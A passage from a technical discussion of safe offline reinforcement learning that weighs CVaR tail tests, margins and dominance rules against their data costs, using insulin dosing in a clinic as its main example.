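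Keeping the baseline always satisfies a comparison with it, but may not satisfy a fixed budget. Whether a learner can improve on the baseline depends on how good the baseline already is. On PointGoal1, one standard method reached a return of 10.2 with a tail cost of 229, and another reached a return of 25.7 with a tail cost of 110. If the baseline resembled the first method, switching to the second would improve both measures, so meeting the tail requirement would not mean giving up return. If the baseline resembled the second, a learner choosing among the other four standard methods in the comparison would have to abstain, because none of them had a better tail.

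### Worth paying, or a way to freeze a poor baseline?

The argument for accepting the stronger guarantee's drawbacks is that a good average return cannot make up for some harms. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that severe low blood sugar can triple a patient's five-year mortality. They argue that a shortage of data is no reason to drop the safety requirement, because the shortage is what makes the new policy's behavior uncertain.

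The argument against the stronger guarantee is that it can harm patients by keeping them on the old policy. Suppose 1% of patient-weeks under current practice include a severe low and a candidate policy would halve that. In a clinic with 100 patients, each year on the old policy would lead to about 26 more weeks with a severe low. Even if the clinic could observe both policies directly, an ordinary 5% test would need about 3,700 patient-weeks of each for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With only a log from the old policy, and importance weights that are unrelated to outcomes and have an average square of 117, the test would need about 147,000 patient-weeks, or 28 years of data. During that time, the guarantee would protect patients from a candidate that might be worse, but they would keep having severe lows at the current rate.

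Neither argument is stronger in every case, and I expect the choice to depend on how bad the baseline's worst outcomes are. The tail test seems well worth its drawbacks when current practice has tolerable bad outcomes and a new policy could fail in ways the log hardly covers. If the bad outcomes are the reason for seeking a new policy, abstention should lead to collecting better data, for instance through a small supervised trial.

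### Less conservative rules

The most direct way to reduce the number of episodes needed is to allow a positive margin ζ. At ζ = 0.5, the 10% CVaR test accepts C after about 2,950 episodes of each policy instead of 4,600, and it accepts D after about 47,000. But a policy can then pass without being an improvement, as Galesloot and colleagues note. If each accepted policy becomes the next baseline, the losses can add up to 10ζ over ten rounds. Comparing every candidate with the original behavior policy's returns prevents this accumulation, as long as those records still describe current patients.

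Testing fewer and less extreme levels saves more episodes. In the example with C, dropping the 1% CVaR and keeping the 5% reduces the requirement from 166,000 episodes to 6,600. A limit on how often very bad returns occur can restore some of the lost protection with few episodes, because it involves no division by α. If 183 on-policy episodes contain no return below 4, a clinic can be 97.5% confident that the probability of such a return is under 2%. C would pass that check, while B, which returns 0 in 5% of episodes, would almost certainly fail. The limit does not control how bad the rare episodes are.

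Requiring second-order instead of first-order dominance also reduces the number of episodes needed, provided that the margin applies to the expected shortfall below each target instead of to CVaR. With a margin of 0.1 at every target, about 27,000 episodes of each policy are enough to certify both C and D. This margin allows the 10% CVaR to fall by up to 1 and the 1% CVaR by up to 10, so the guarantee gradually weakens toward the extreme tail, where the data could not have supported a stronger one.

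Before running any test, the clinic can also reduce the amount of data it will need by changing what it proposes and how it collects data. Over 50 decisions, a candidate with an average squared weight of 1.1 per decision needs 117 times the on-policy data, while one closer to current practice, with an average of 1.01, needs 1.6 times. Randomizing a dosing rule once per day or once per patient, as in the diabetes experiment, keeps the weights from multiplying with every injection.

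When there is too little data even for these rules, Thomas and colleagues mention a weaker standard, which is to return a policy only if nobody could use the available data to show with high confidence that it is unsafe. This standard protects the clinic from a charge of negligence better than it protects the patients, because it accepts almost any policy when data are scarce, as do the tests that take dominance as the null hypothesis.
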